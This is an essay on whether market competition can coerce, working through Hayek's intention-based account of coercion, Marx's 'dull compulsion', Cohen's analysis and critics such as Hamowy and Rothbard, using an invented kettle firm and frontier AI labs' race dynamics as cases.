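# Can market competition coerce? Hayek, Marx and G. A. Cohen, and the case of AI labs

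## What it means to say that competition leaves no choice

Market competition puts pressure on nearly everyone who buys, sells or works for a living, and people under that pressure often say it leaves them no choice. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such pressure can amount to coercion. The answer depends on whether coercion requires someone who coerces, and on whether people can lose freedom through a situation that nobody designed. Friedrich Hayek, Karl Marx and G. A. Cohen each gave an influential answer, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are a new case for testing those answers.

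A small invented firm illustrates the disagreement. Marlow Kettles sells 10,000 kettles a month at $30 each. Materials cost $17 a kettle, the 40 workers earn $2,500 a month each ($100,000 in all), and rent and loan payments are $18,000 a month. That leaves the owner, Ruth Marlow, with $12,000 a month. A rival, Brightwell, then finds a way to assemble kettles with half the staff and drops its price to $25. Marlow begins to lose another 500 customers to Brightwell each month.

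Ruth Marlow works out what she can do. If she holds her price, the firm makes a loss from the second month, and its $60,000 reserve runs out in the sixth. If she matches Brightwell's price and keeps everyone on, she loses $38,000 a month even if every customer stays. If she copies Brightwell's method, dismisses 20 people and charges $25, she gets back to a profit of $12,000 a month once her customers return. She dismisses the 20 people and tells them, "We had no choice."

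Real companies give similar explanations. When Jaguar Land Rover announced 4,000 job cuts in September 2026, its chief executive, PB Balaji, pointed to "technological change amidst intense competition", according to AP's *Jaguar Land Rover will cut 4,000 jobs to reduce costs* (2026). Some executives reject such explanations. Melanie Dulbecco, who runs Torani, a flavoured syrup maker that has never had mass layoffs, says "layoffs are a choice", as Burleigh reported in *As 570,000 workers watched their jobs get culled this year* (2026).

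### Markets, wages and capital

A market is an institution in which people and organisations exchange goods and services, usually for a sum of money, the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) explains that sellers have to compete for buyers because buyers look for the best deal, and that buyers have to compete for sellers for the same reason. Where there are many buyers and sellers of much the same thing, each typically takes the going price as given. Each customer who stopped buying from Marlow saw two similar kettles, one of which was $5 cheaper, and they did not agree among themselves to punish Marlow.

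Wage labour is work done for agreed pay, with the product going to the employer. Capital is wealth, such as money, buildings or machines, that its owner puts into production in the hope of getting more back. Marx used the word more widely, for the relation between those who own such things and those who must work for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines capitalism as a system in which private owners hold the capital. Such a system typically creates pressure to find profitable investments, and it puts owners and non-owners in unequal positions.

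That inequality matters for the kettle story because Ruth Marlow and the workers she dismisses might all say they have "no choice", and this could be true of the workers but false of her. Marlow has capital and is afraid of losing it, while the workers have little or none and need another employer soon.

### Four claims in one phrase

"We had no choice" can carry at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

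The most modest claim is that competition pressed the firm by making it more expensive to carry on as before. Marlow's accounts show this, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate would deny it.

The claim that competition forced the firm is stronger. In Cohen's sense, someone is forced to do a thing when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative to it, though they may have other alternatives. Ruth Marlow had several, but most of them led to bankruptcy. Whether all of them did depends partly on what competition is supposed to have forced her to do. With Brightwell's method she needed half as many hours of work, so she could have kept all 40 people on half time and half pay and saved the same $50,000. Perhaps few of them could have lived on that. But competition may have forced her to cut $50,000 from the wage bill without forcing her to dismiss anyone, and an owner who says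 "no choice" tends to treat the two as the same.

A third claim is that someone coerced the firm. Coercion here means one person threatening another with harm to get them to serve the threatener's purpose. Philosophers argue over the details, but almost all of them assume that only a person or group can coerce, and that circumstances cannot, as Kiener notes in *Coercion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives having to take part in a capitalist economy as an example of what people popularly call coercion, then sets that broader usage aside. This report uses "compulsion" for the broader sense, meaning any pressure that leaves someone little real choice, whether or not a person applies it.

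The last claim is that Marlow was unfree to keep its 40 workers at their old hours and pay. Many theorists distinguish being unfree to do something from merely being unable to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference with a house. If you lock me in, I am both unable and unfree to leave; if a snowdrift blocks the door, I am only unable. Theorists disagree about whether recession, poverty and unemployment make people unfree or only unable to do things. For those who count only obstacles that other people intend, these conditions can reduce a person's options without reducing their freedom. Those who count any obstacle that other people's actions cause can call the same conditions a loss of freedom. Some see no principled difference between unfreedom and inability, so on their view the snowdrift also makes me unfree.

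Some of the four claims can be true when others are false. A flood can force a family out of its home although nobody has coerced them. A thug who threatens to break my window unless I kill someone is trying to coerce me, but the threat does not force me to kill anyone, because a broken window is an acceptable alternative to murder. If a law bars Marlow from selling kettles in a country where it never wanted to trade, the law makes the firm unfree to sell there but puts no pressure on it.

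### Between a gunman and a flood

Most discussions of coercion start from the robber who says "Your money or your life". Kiener distinguishes this from physical coercion, such as pushing a person to the floor, because the robber works through the victim's own decision, by making handing over the money the only way to stay alive. The robber makes a demand, will inflict the harm if the victim refuses, and gets the money if the victim gives in.

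A flood may leave its victims just as few options, and it may kill them, but it involves no demand. Nobody can bargain with it or reasonably resent it, and it has no purpose that people serve by leaving their homes.

Market pressure seems to lie somewhere between these. Unlike rising water, it results from people's choices. Brightwell's managers chose their new method and thousands of shoppers chose the cheaper kettle. If they had chosen differently, Marlow would still employ 40 people at full pay. But none of them intended the dismissals, and most of the shoppers have never heard of Ruth Marlow. Brightwell would prefer her to do nothing, because it gains another 500 customers every month she holds her price. A firm that undercuts its rival usually hopes the rival won't respond, which is odd for a supposed coercer, since a robber wants his victim to comply.

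How we classify such pressure affects the defence of markets generally. Some defenders argue that markets are justified because interfering with voluntary exchange infringes freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets, the strength of that argument depends on whether only coercive state rules count as infringements, or also obstacles that arise from the decisions of many anonymous people.

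Real cases usually mix competition with other pressures. AP lists cheaper Chinese electric cars among Jaguar Land Rover's troubles, along with American tariffs on British-made cars and a cyberattack that stopped production for a month. The makers of the cheaper cars were trying to sell cars. The American government imposed its tariffs deliberately, though on British carmakers in general, and the hackers attacked deliberately. All three cost the company money, so we can't tell from the size of a loss whether anyone coerced the company, only from who did what and why.

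### Hayek, Marx and Cohen

Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and a leading twentieth-century defender of free markets. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argues that ordinary market pressure, like a flood, is not coercion, because coercion requires a person who intends it. He accepts that a person may act "under great pressure" without being coerced.

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), the German philosopher and critic of capitalism Karl Marx (1818–1883) was mainly interested in how an economy can keep people working for others without physical force. He called the economic need that does this "dull compulsion", and he held that competition constrains the owners too.

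Cohen (1941–2009) was a Canadian philosopher who taught in London and Oxford. He restated parts of Marx in the style of analytic philosophy, using explicit definitions and small imagined cases. His most relevant works here are two essays, "Capitalism, Freedom and the Proletariat" (1979) and "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). Cohen argued that the structure of people's situation can force them to do things, and that a group can be collectively unfree even if each member is individually free. People in a locked room are in this position if any one of them may leave, but only one.

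Hayek, Marx and Cohen were asking somewhat different questions. Hayek asked what a free society must prevent, Marx asked how capitalism keeps itself going, and Cohen asked what the ordinary meaning of "forced" implies about workers' freedom. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about words, since Hayek could accept much of what Marx says about compulsion without calling it coercion. But they would still disagree about whether pressure that nobody intends can take away a person's freedom.

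The new case comes from frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company nonetheless faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI can become more dangerous when the pursuit of profit sets off a race to the bottom among the companies building it.

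These companies are in a very different position from Marlow Kettles, and even more so from the workers Marx had in mind. Labs say they risk losing capital and staff if they fall behind. Can competition coerce such a company, or force it, or does it only put pressure on it? Which of the three accounts best describes the company's position?

### Why the choice of word matters

The question matters most obviously for freedom, which Hayek defines as the absence of coercion. On that definition, a society can be fully free even if many of its members have very few options, as long as nobody uses threats to steer them. Someone who thinks market pressure can itself make people unfree would see a loss of freedom in the same society, and would say that this loss needs justifying, much as police powers do.

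The choice of word also affects whom we blame. Coercion normally excuses people, at least partly, for what they do, and it can invalidate their consent. If a person coerced Ruth Marlow, the 20 workers should be angry at that person. If competition forced her but nobody coerced her, she may have an excuse, but there is no obvious culprit to blame instead. If she was only pressed, she is responsible for the decision.

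Kiener points out that a threat serious enough to count as coercion for one purpose may be too slight for another, which is why a threat to break your window does not excuse you for killing someone. The same is probably true of market pressure. The prospect of bankruptcy might excuse dismissing 20 people, but it would not excuse selling a kettle that electrocutes its users. An AI lab that pleads competition has to meet the same test, which weighs the harm it risks against what it would actually lose by waiting.

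Pressure can also be bad without anybody having done wrong. Garnett argues in *Coercion* that the idea of coercion covers two overlapping concepts, one for a type of moral wrong and one for a type of moral bad, and that keeping them apart helps with disputes about economic transactions. Ruth Marlow's position might be bad in a way that deserves attention even though Brightwell and its customers have wronged no one.

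Courts can punish a robber and set aside a contract signed at gunpoint, but the case of the 500 departing customers has no defendant. If the trouble lies in a situation that all the kettle makers share, the remedy has to change that situation for all of them. A legislature could, for instance, require every kettle maker to give dismissed workers six months' pay, so that Marlow would not fall behind Brightwell by treating its staff decently. *Pacing the Frontier* seeks a similar kind of remedy. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier, and it accuses no particular rival. Such rules need penalties behind them, however, and Hayek lists the state's threats of punishment among the plain cases of coercion, so on his usage the remedy introduces coercion that was absent from the competition itself.

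## Hayek: coercion requires a person who intends it

Hayek sets out his idea of coercion in the ninth chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*. He admits that "coercion" is nearly as troublesome a word as "liberty", because he thinks we don't clearly separate what other people do to us from what physical circumstances do to us. English has two words that mark the difference. Circumstances can compel me to do something, but if I say I was coerced, I imply that some person did it.

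On Hayek's account, Ruth Marlow, the owner of the kettle firm, could therefore truthfully say that circumstances compelled her to dismiss 20 workers. She would be misusing the word "coerced" if she said that competition had coerced her, however bad the firm's finances were.

Hayek's coercer, like the robber with a gun, arranges his victim's alternatives so that the least painful one is what the coercer wants. The victim still chooses, but in Hayek's phrase, "my mind is made someone else's tool". If a stronger man grips my hand and drags a pen across a contract, I have not acted at all. Hayek classes that as violence, which is as bad as coercion but different from it.

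People can change what I do without coercing me, for example by blocking my path or borrowing the library book I wanted. Hayek goes further and says that people may even harm me knowingly, and know that I will change my plans as a result, without coercing me. Coercion requires both a threat of harm and the intention to bring about certain conduct by means of that threat.

Brightwell had no such intention when it cut its price. Suppose instead that its sales director had phoned Marlow and threatened that, unless she stopped supplying supermarkets, Brightwell would sell below cost in every town where she had customers until she closed. The price cut and her losses might be the same, but on Hayek's definition this would be coercion, because someone would be using the threat of harm to control what she does.

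Hayek accepts something close to this case in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He warns that a monopolist who can charge different customers different prices may offer especially good terms only in the region where a newcomer is getting started. He says that the monopolist can use this power to coerce particular people or firms, and that the law should prohibit discrimination that aims to enforce a certain conduct in the market. So he thinks that whether one firm coerces another in the course of business depends on what it is trying to make the other do.

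### The hostess, the painter and the hungry man

Most dealings between people come with conditions, which Hayek distinguishes from threats. A hostess may invite me only if I dress and behave as she likes. A famous artist may refuse to paint my portrait for less than a very high fee. I may want the invitation or the portrait badly, and nobody else can supply that artist's work, but I can live without either. The terms a person sets do not coerce me as long as that person's services are not crucial to my existence or to preserving what I most value.

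The same goes for employers in normal times. Hayek says an employer who dismisses a worker may cause pain but cannot coerce, because he removes only one opportunity among many to earn a living.

Hayek then applies the idea to a man who takes a distasteful job at a very low wage, from the only employer who will have him, because he and perhaps his family face starvation. Hayek grants that the man acts under great pressure and may be "at the mercy" of the employer, but denies that the employer or anybody else coerces him. Whatever put him in this position, such as the closure of a mill, was not meant to make him do anything in particular. Its effect on his freedom, Hayek writes, "is not different from that of any natural calamity", such as a fire or a flood.

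That is a claim about freedom as well as blame. Hayek holds that nobody wronged the hungry man, and also that the mill's closure did not make him less free, even though somebody decided to close it. One could accept the first claim and reject the second. Hayek accepts both because, for him, an obstacle that people cause without aiming it at anyone reduces freedom no more than the weather does.

Hayek's clear cases of coercion include conquerors who make a subject people work for them, gangsters who extort "protection" money, and blackmailers. Coercion need not be violent or come from the powerful. Hayek thinks a horde of cunning boys could drive an unpopular person out of town with small obstacles. He also thinks great wealth alone does not give someone the power to coerce. His example is Henry Ford, who had immense powers but could not make particular people serve whatever purposes he chose.

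### Why intention matters so much

The hungry man might reasonably ask why he should care whether his hunger serves anyone's purpose. Hayek's best answer is that if one other person controls the facts on which my plans depend, that person also controls my actions. People achieve most of their aims through a chain of connected actions, so they need to predict, at least roughly, the facts they will meet along the way. Physical circumstances are often unpredictable, but they "will not maliciously frustrate our aims".

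The argument can be made more strongly than Hayek makes it. I can escape a flood by moving to higher ground, but a blackmailer who learns that I have come into money raises his price. He can use whatever I do to improve my position to his own advantage, so my intelligence ends up benefiting him. The hungry man in the bad job has few options, but he can still use what he knows to help himself. He can save a little, ask around for something better, or learn a trade in the evenings, and nobody has an interest in stopping him.

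Hayek adds that coercion harms everyone else too, because people who serve another's design cannot make the greatest contribution of which they are capable.

He also thinks the impersonality of markets protects people. Sellers serve us for their own reasons and mostly take no interest in what we do with the goods. If they sold only to people whose aims they approved of, we would all depend heavily on our neighbours' beliefs. Where many people own property and many employers are hiring, nobody has to depend on one particular person for the essentials of life. In Hayek's view, a person with almost no property can therefore be free, because competition takes away the coercive power an owner would otherwise have.

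Hayek contrasts this with a state that employs everybody. He quotes Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, who wrote that in such a country "opposition means death by slow starvation". A worker there may be no hungrier than a man in a market economy who takes the only job he can find. But an official can now make him go hungry for disobeying, and relent if he obeys. I find this the most persuasive part of Hayek's case, because the hardship is the same in both situations and the only difference is whether someone can use it to control the worker.

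Hayek's remaining reason is that calling competition coercive misuses the word. In a footnote, he quotes the reviewer Bertram Willcox, who wrote that "peaceable competition, based on free choice, fairly reeks of coercion". Willcox reasoned that a seller who sets a price coerces buyers into paying, doing without or going elsewhere. Hayek calls this an "abuse of the term" and traces it largely to the economist John Commons, though he also points to Robert Hale. If every price coerces, we could end coercion only by ending trade. Hayek writes in the main text that "liberty can be so defined as to make it impossible of attainment".

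This argument is weaker than it looks, because Hayek himself conceded in 1961 that nobody has found a way to prevent coercion altogether, even in his narrow sense, and that we can only reduce it. So he can't object to a definition merely because it makes perfect liberty impossible. He also treats coercion as a matter of degree and wants the state to prevent only its more severe forms. Someone who defined coercion more broadly could do the same, and leave ordinary prices alone while worrying about starvation wages. The only remaining point is practical. If "coercion" covers both the gangster and the shopkeeper, we can no longer use the word to identify whom to stop. That is a good reason to keep "coercion" and "compulsion" separate, but it doesn't show that compulsion has no effect on freedom.

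### Impersonal and general

Hayek supports his view of markets with a view of law. He imagines a chief who directs his people's every action by command, so that they become merely his tools. If the chief gives general instructions instead, his people begin to use their own judgement. If rules apply equally to everyone, and whoever made them had no particular person or result in mind, Hayek thinks that those who obey them are no longer subject to another's will at all.

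Such rules work on people much as laws of nature do. I know that if I build a bonfire on my living-room floor, my house will burn down, and that if I set fire to my neighbour's house, I will go to jail. I can plan around both. Hayek thinks that even taxes and military service, which people usually can't avoid, lose most of the evil of coercion when they are predictable.

Hayek ends this part of the book by quoting, with approval, a passage by Michael Polanyi, the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher, about people who adjust to one another on their own initiative under uniform laws. Polanyi says that no specific command determines what they do, and that "the compulsion to which they are subject is impersonal and general". Both men therefore accepted that people in a free society are under compulsion, but held that compulsion of this kind is compatible with freedom. If I am free under a general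 law that police enforce, it seems to follow that I am free under a market price, which nobody decreed and no police enforce.

But the argument needs more than impersonality and generality. Hayek admits that even general, equal rules "may possibly constitute severe restrictions on liberty". He thinks this unlikely, because lawmakers must live under the same rules, and he suggests that religion is almost the only ground on which people have imposed such restrictions on everybody. Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, objects in Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. He imagines a rule that enslaves everyone every third year, which would be general, predictable and aimed at nobody in particular, but plainly despotic.

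Hayek could answer that the slaves would spend their third year serving somebody else's purposes, while a person who responds to a price serves their own. I think that is the right answer, but it again rests entirely on whose purposes a person serves. Knowing that market pressure is impersonal is not enough to determine whether it takes freedom away.

In a special issue on the book, Cosmos + Taxis (2026), Brian Kogelmann also points out that Hayek values clear, stable laws because they let people plan their lives, yet markets wreck plans just as bad laws do. The motor car, for example, wrecked the plans of many people who had trained and invested to drive horse-drawn buggies. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared for the people who knitted for a living. If planning matters so much, why would Hayek not protect plans from the market as she did? Kogelmann proposes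 replacing planning, as the ideal of a good life, with John Stuart Mill's ideal of exercising one's creative powers, which both the rule of law and open markets encourage.

In the same issue of Cosmos + Taxis, Vlad Tarko argues that Hayek's idea of freedom changed between *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and *The Constitution of Liberty*. In the earlier book Hayek was mainly concerned with how many choices and opportunities people have, and in the later one with whether their plans are their own. That would explain why the later Hayek does not count a price cut that wipes out most of Ruth Marlow's options as a loss of freedom. It does not solve Kogelmann's puzzle, though, because her old plan has still failed.

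### Did Hayek himself speak of "impersonal coercion"?

Hayek knew how disruptive competition is. In a 1968 lecture in German, he described it as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody knows in advance, such as which goods are scarce or how cheaply someone could make them. Competition works partly by disappointing people, who learn from a falling price that what they do has become less important, often for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Once a few people have found a better method, everyone else who depends on the market has to copy it.

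In Marcellus Snow's English translation of *Der Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren*, Hayek (2002) says that competition represents "a kind of impersonal coercion". Impersonal coercion is a contradiction in terms under his 1960 definition, so critics could reasonably ask whether he had changed his mind.

He probably had not. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) quotes another English version of the passage, from a 2014 collection of Hayek's essays, in which the phrase is "a kind of impersonal compulsion". Hayek (1978) had included the lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, in an English book of his own, so "compulsion" is more likely to be the word he wanted. German commonly uses *Zwang* for both coercion and compulsion, which may be why the translations differ.

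Hayek makes equally strong statements in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He writes that in competition a small number of people "makes it necessary for larger numbers to do what they do not like", such as working harder or changing their habits. He adds that those who stick to their old ways must not be protected, even if their position declines in absolute terms. In the same chapter, "Government Policy and the Market", he argues that economists need not assume that people are rational, because competition will make it necessary for them to act rationally to maintain themselves.

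None of this contradicts his definition, since the few who lead the way do not intend the others' discomfort as a means to anything. In the 1968 lecture he even says that competition changes people's behaviour in ways that no command could. So he agreed with the market's critics about how strong the pressure is, but denied that it is coercion or that it makes people unfree.

DBx, who writes on the blog Cafe Hayek, concludes from the passage that nobody can escape compulsion, so we must choose between compulsion by nature, the market and the state. He says the market's is the easiest to live with. That may be true, but it is a different argument from Hayek's in 1960. Defending it requires comparing how harsh each compulsion is in practice, rather than relying on the definition of coercion.

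### The only spring in the oasis

Hayek thinks the terms on which someone offers a service do not usually amount to coercion, but he allows exceptions. In his main exception, people settle around an oasis, assuming that they will always be able to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dries up, they find that they must do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands or die. Hayek calls this "a clear case of coercion".

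Two of his other exceptions concern work. In times of acute unemployment, an employer can use the threat of dismissal to get workers to do things outside their contract. In a mining town, the manager may exercise "an entirely arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a man he dislikes. Hayek says such conditions would be rare in a prosperous competitive society, but offers no figures.

All these cases still involve a person who makes demands, so Hayek has not given up the requirement of intention. But he now treats withholding a benefit as a threat of harm, because the victim cannot do without it. He later generalised the point in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he writes that a business's power over other people's conduct comes less from its size than from its "capacity to withhold services on which people are dependent". A firm that makes ball bearings so well that it drives out every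 rival has no such power as long as it supplies everyone on the same terms.

Hayek therefore proposes that the law should usually require a monopolist who might acquire coercive power to charge all customers the same price. The owner of the spring could then no longer single out a settler and demand that she vote for his brother. But he could still charge every settler $1,000 a gallon, which suggests that Hayek was worried about monopolists giving orders rather than charging high prices.

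### Hamowy's questions and Hayek's reply

Ronald Hamowy, who took his doctorate under Hayek at Chicago, criticised these exceptions in a 1961 essay, reprinted as *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (Hamowy, 1981). He starts with the hostess example and describes a guest who cares intensely about his social standing, which will suffer badly if he misses Saturday's party. The guest's dinner jacket is at the cleaners, and his tailor needs a week to make another. If the host insists on formal dress, he threatens one of the things the guest most values, so Hayek's account, taken literally, implies that the host coerces him. The same is true if the host demands that the guest wash all the silver and china.

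Hayek had a partial defence in the book, where he says he is concerned with threats that would move a normal, average person. But Hamowy's example shows that "what I most value" is a loose test, because people value different things.

Hamowy's questions about the oasis are harder. He asks what a reasonable price for water is. If that means the competitive price, nobody can know it when there is no competition. He also asks whether coercion begins at one dollar a gallon, or ten, or a thousand, and what we should say if the owner asks only for the settlers' friendship. He then supposes that the owner thinks the spring sacred and refuses to sell at any price. This owner is not trying to make the settlers do anything, so by Hayek's definition he does not coerce them. Yet they are worse off than if he had sold them water at a high price, because they will die of thirst.

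Hayek answered in the same journal that year. In the reprinted reply, *Freedom and Coercion* (Hayek 1981), he accepts that his exposition may have been partly to blame and adds the condition that the coercer's action must leave the victim worse off, in the victim's own view, than if the coercer had not acted. Someone who merely adds an option therefore cannot be coercing, however high the price or however much he gains from the deal.

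Under the new condition, the host does not coerce the guest. The guest could not have gone without an invitation, so a conditional invitation leaves him no worse off. Hamowy later objected that the guest would have been happier if the host had never thought of giving a party, and Rothbard repeats this objection. I think it misses the point, because the guest's distress would then come from the party, not from the condition on the invitation.

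But the owner of the spring also adds an option, since without his offer the settlers would have no water. Hayek admits that "the exact distinction may be difficult to state". He groups the oasis with other emergencies in which only one person can help, such as when only one doctor can perform an urgent operation. People in that position, he says, should have a moral and legal obligation to help, though they may claim normal payment from those who can afford it. Because others regard this help as among their "rights to be counted upon", he argues, a rescuer who will give it only on unusual terms makes their situation worse, and so coerces them. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who held that the usual reasons for respecting property no longer apply in the extreme scarcity of a siege.

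This answers part of what Hamowy asked. The owner of the sacred spring may not be a coercer, but he breaches a duty, and the law can make him sell. The settlers in Hayek's story arrived when there were two springs, so last year's price gives a rough idea of the normal price. There is no such comparison where there was never a second spring, and a past price can't show whether asking for friendship is an unusual term.

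The reply also conflicts with Hayek's ninth chapter, where he refused to define coercion in terms of rights or legitimate expectations. He argued that we recognise rights partly to prevent coercion, so we can't use them to explain what coercion is. A year later he explained the oasis case by what people have a right to count on. If the settlers have a right to water on normal terms, the owner who exploits them is threatening them, and if they have no such right, he is making them an offer. Someone who thinks hungry workers have a right to a living wage could say that Hayek's starving man is being threatened too, and Hayek's definition would give no reason to reject that claim. The philosopher Robert Nozick later built moral baselines of this kind into his own theory of coercion.

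### Rothbard's objection from the other side

Rothbard thinks Hayek should not have made the exceptions. He limits coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against a person or their justly held property. On this view, refusing an exchange is never coercive, because the freedom to trade includes the freedom not to. An employer who dismisses a worker is only refusing to keep buying their labour. Rothbard argues that the miners moved to the mining town voluntarily and may leave, and that the owner of the spring may charge what buyers will pay, or sell nothing, because the owner did not poison the other springs or create the desert.

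Rothbard supports this with the example of the only doctor in a town during an epidemic. He argues that if she coerces people by refusing to treat them, then it must be proper, and not coercive, for them to force her to work, which would be slavery. He thinks the coercion that the law should stop must be either violence or refusal to exchange, and cannot be both.

I don't think the dilemma holds. It is consistent to say that the doctor coerces a patient if she demands his house in return for an operation, and that dragging her to the hospital would coerce her. Hayek himself accepts that the state has to coerce in order to prevent coercion. Which of the two the law should tolerate is a separate question, and one option is to fine the doctor, which is much less severe than enslaving her.

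Rothbard's definition is much simpler, and applying it never requires working out a reasonable price. But it excludes cases that Hayek thought were obviously coercion. By this definition, a blackmailer who threatens only to publish a secret coerces nobody, because he uses no violence. The owner of the spring could also make the settlers his servants for life without reducing anyone's freedom. Hayek wanted a concept that explains what is wrong with being at another person's command, and violence is only one way people end up in that position.

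### How much the exception costs

Hayek's exception for indispensable goods is consistent with his rule that coercion requires a person who intends it. In the oasis example, that person is the owner of the spring, who uses the settlers' thirst to get what he wants from them, so the example does not show that a market coerces.

An example helps to show what Hayek was trying to protect. Suppose ten families each own a spring, and drought has made water so scarce that each charges $50 a day. A settler may have to spend everything she earns on water. But if one of the owners tells her to stop going to church, she can buy from the other nine. Now suppose a single family owns all ten springs and charges $40. She is $10 a day better off, but she has to worry about what that family thinks of her religion. Hayek would say she was freer at $50. I think he would be pointing to something real that we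 would miss if we looked only at how hard her life is.

But on Hayek's account, the $50 has no bearing on the settler's freedom. A settler who can choose among ten owners but can't do without water, and who works all day to pay for it, is in his view as free as someone who can retire tomorrow.

The exception is a bigger problem for what Hayek says about the hungry man. He too depends on a single person for his survival, because only one employer will hire him. Hayek could say that the settlers had come to rely on the water, whereas this man never had a claim to the job, and that the employer asks only for ordinary work. But if the employer also wants the man's daughter to clean his house for nothing, the case looks very like the mining town. And if the wage is far below what such work normally earns, it looks like a rescue on unusual terms, which Hayek counted as coercion in 1961. Whether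 the employer is coercing the man therefore depends on what the employer asks and on what is normal, and Hayek was too quick to say that he is not.

By Hayek's definition, circumstances that nobody intended cannot coerce anyone, but they can still affect whether a particular demand is coercive. A threat of dismissal is harmless in a boom, when the worker can easily find another job, but Hayek says the same threat can become an instrument of coercion when unemployment is acute.

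## Marx: how markets compel workers and owners

Hayek compared the hungry man's position to the effects of a fire or a flood, and had little to say about why so many people own nothing they could live on. Marx starts from that question. He argues in *Capital Volume One* that English landowners and governments put people in this position, often violently, and that afterwards employers seldom had to use violence because hunger was enough to make people work for them. He also argues that the owners who gain from this are under pressure themselves, since each has to keep up with their cheapest rivals.

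### How need replaced the whip

Marx tells the history in a chapter on "bloody legislation". From the late fifteenth century, English lords dismissed their retainers and landowners drove peasants off the land, faster than the new workshops could hire them. Many became beggars or thieves, and Parliament treated them as people who had chosen not to work. A law of 1530 punished able-bodied beggars with whipping and prison. A later law of the same reign added the loss of half an ear for a second arrest and death for a third. Under a law of 1547, anyone who refused to work became the slave of the person who had reported them.

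Other laws kept wages down. From 1349 Parliament limited what employers could pay, and under an Elizabethan statute an employer who paid above the limit faced ten days in prison, while a worker who accepted the pay faced 21. Parliament didn't repeal the wage laws until 1813, when, according to Marx, employers had long been strong enough to do without them.

Marx writes that once capitalist production has fully developed, the "dull compulsion of economic relations" completes the worker's subjection to the capitalist, and direct force becomes the exception.

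A medieval lord could not rely on hunger alone to make peasants work for him. As the philosopher Søren Mau (2021) explains in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, peasants had their own means of production, so the lord had to threaten them. A slave had nothing, but his master fed him whether or not he worked, so he worked out of fear. Wage workers, by contrast, are what Marx calls free in a double sense. They are free to make contracts, because nobody owns them and they can turn down any job. They are also "free" of land, tools and anything else they could use to make a living by themselves. The second sense is ironic, but the argument depends on it, because people who were free only in the first sense could support themselves without taking a job.

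Marx therefore says that workers are "compelled to sell it voluntarily", where "it" is labour-power, their capacity to work. Each contract is voluntary in the ordinary legal sense, because nobody makes a worker accept a job from a particular employer. But workers are still compelled, because they have to accept a job from some employer, and usually soon.

There is some evidence that people did work less when they could live on less work. In his chapter on the working day, Marx reports that for much of the eighteenth century, English labourers outside agriculture could live for a week on four days' wages and saw no reason to work the other two. An anonymous author complained in 1770 that a man who earns a shilling a day has to work five days if his week's necessities cost five shillings, but will stop after four days if they cost four. Some writers of the time concluded that the government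 should tax necessities so that labourers would have to work all six days.

A minister who took that advice would come close to coercing people in Hayek's sense, because he would be using their hunger to make them behave in a particular way. If a bad harvest raised the price of bread by the same amount, labourers would work the same extra day, but nobody would have coerced them. The two cases differ under Hayek's theory, but Marx was more interested in the extra day of work common to both.

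Marx's history is better evidence that need can replace force than that it fully did. Later in the chapter on legislation, he notes that in 1873 a worker who broke a contract could still face criminal charges, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil suit. A law of 1871 had also imposed special penalties on strikers. These laws suggest that force was more than an exception. An English Tory whom Marx quotes gives a simpler explanation for the end of the wage laws, that population growth made them unnecessary. Marx partly agrees, since he thinks a constant surplus of unemployed workers holds wages down, but he thinks capitalist production keeps creating this surplus whatever the birth rate.

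### Power that gives no orders

Marx's German phrase is *stummer Zwang*. Translators of Hayek's 1968 lecture later disagreed over how to render the same noun, *Zwang*. For Marx's adjective, *stummer*, the standard older English version uses "dull". Spectre's *Abstract Models, Concrete Frictions* notes that Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation uses "silent", and Mau insists on "mute". "Dull" suggests something like a persistent ache, whereas "mute" means that nobody tells the worker what to do.

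Mau thinks most theories of how capitalism survives recognise only two forms of power, violence and ideology, and he adds a third. Violence rests on the ability to inflict pain and death, and ideology on the ability to affect how people understand themselves and what they take to be just, natural or inevitable. Economic power, his name for mute compulsion, is the ability to rearrange the material conditions people need to live. It acts on people's surroundings, and they then do what is required of them out of self-interest.

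Suppose a landowner wants the villagers to work in his fields. He could send men with clubs, or pay a preacher to teach that such work is a duty. Or he could fence off the common where the villagers graze their cows, and then offer wages. The villagers may hate him and understand exactly what he has done, but they will still come to work. Their grandchildren will come too, even if the grandson who inherits the estate has never thought about the fence and merely pays the usual rate. Hayek might well call the first landowner a coercer, because he used the villagers' need as a means to get their labour. The grandson has no such intention, but the villagers' grandchildren have no more choice than their grandparents had.

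Marx also has a reply to Hayek's point that competition among employers protects workers. In a passage of *Wage Labour and Capital* that Mau quotes, he accepts that workers can leave any particular capitalist whenever they like, but says they cannot leave the whole class of people who buy labour without giving up their livelihood. The settler who can buy water from ten owners is in a similar position. She can be free in Hayek's sense, because she can ignore what any one owner demands, and still be compelled in Marx's sense, because she cannot ignore the price that all ten charge.

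Mau calls economic power "impersonal" because workers are not tied to one owner, nobody in particular moves a market price, and the pressure acts on people's surroundings. These points are fairly easy to accept. He also says that the power belongs to a "social logic", the drive to turn money into more money, rather than to any person or group. This is harder to accept, because a logic can't want or do anything. Without the metaphor, the claim is that, given who owns what, people who don't do what profit requires lose their income. That is enough to explain why workers go to work, but it is less clear whether it should be called power.

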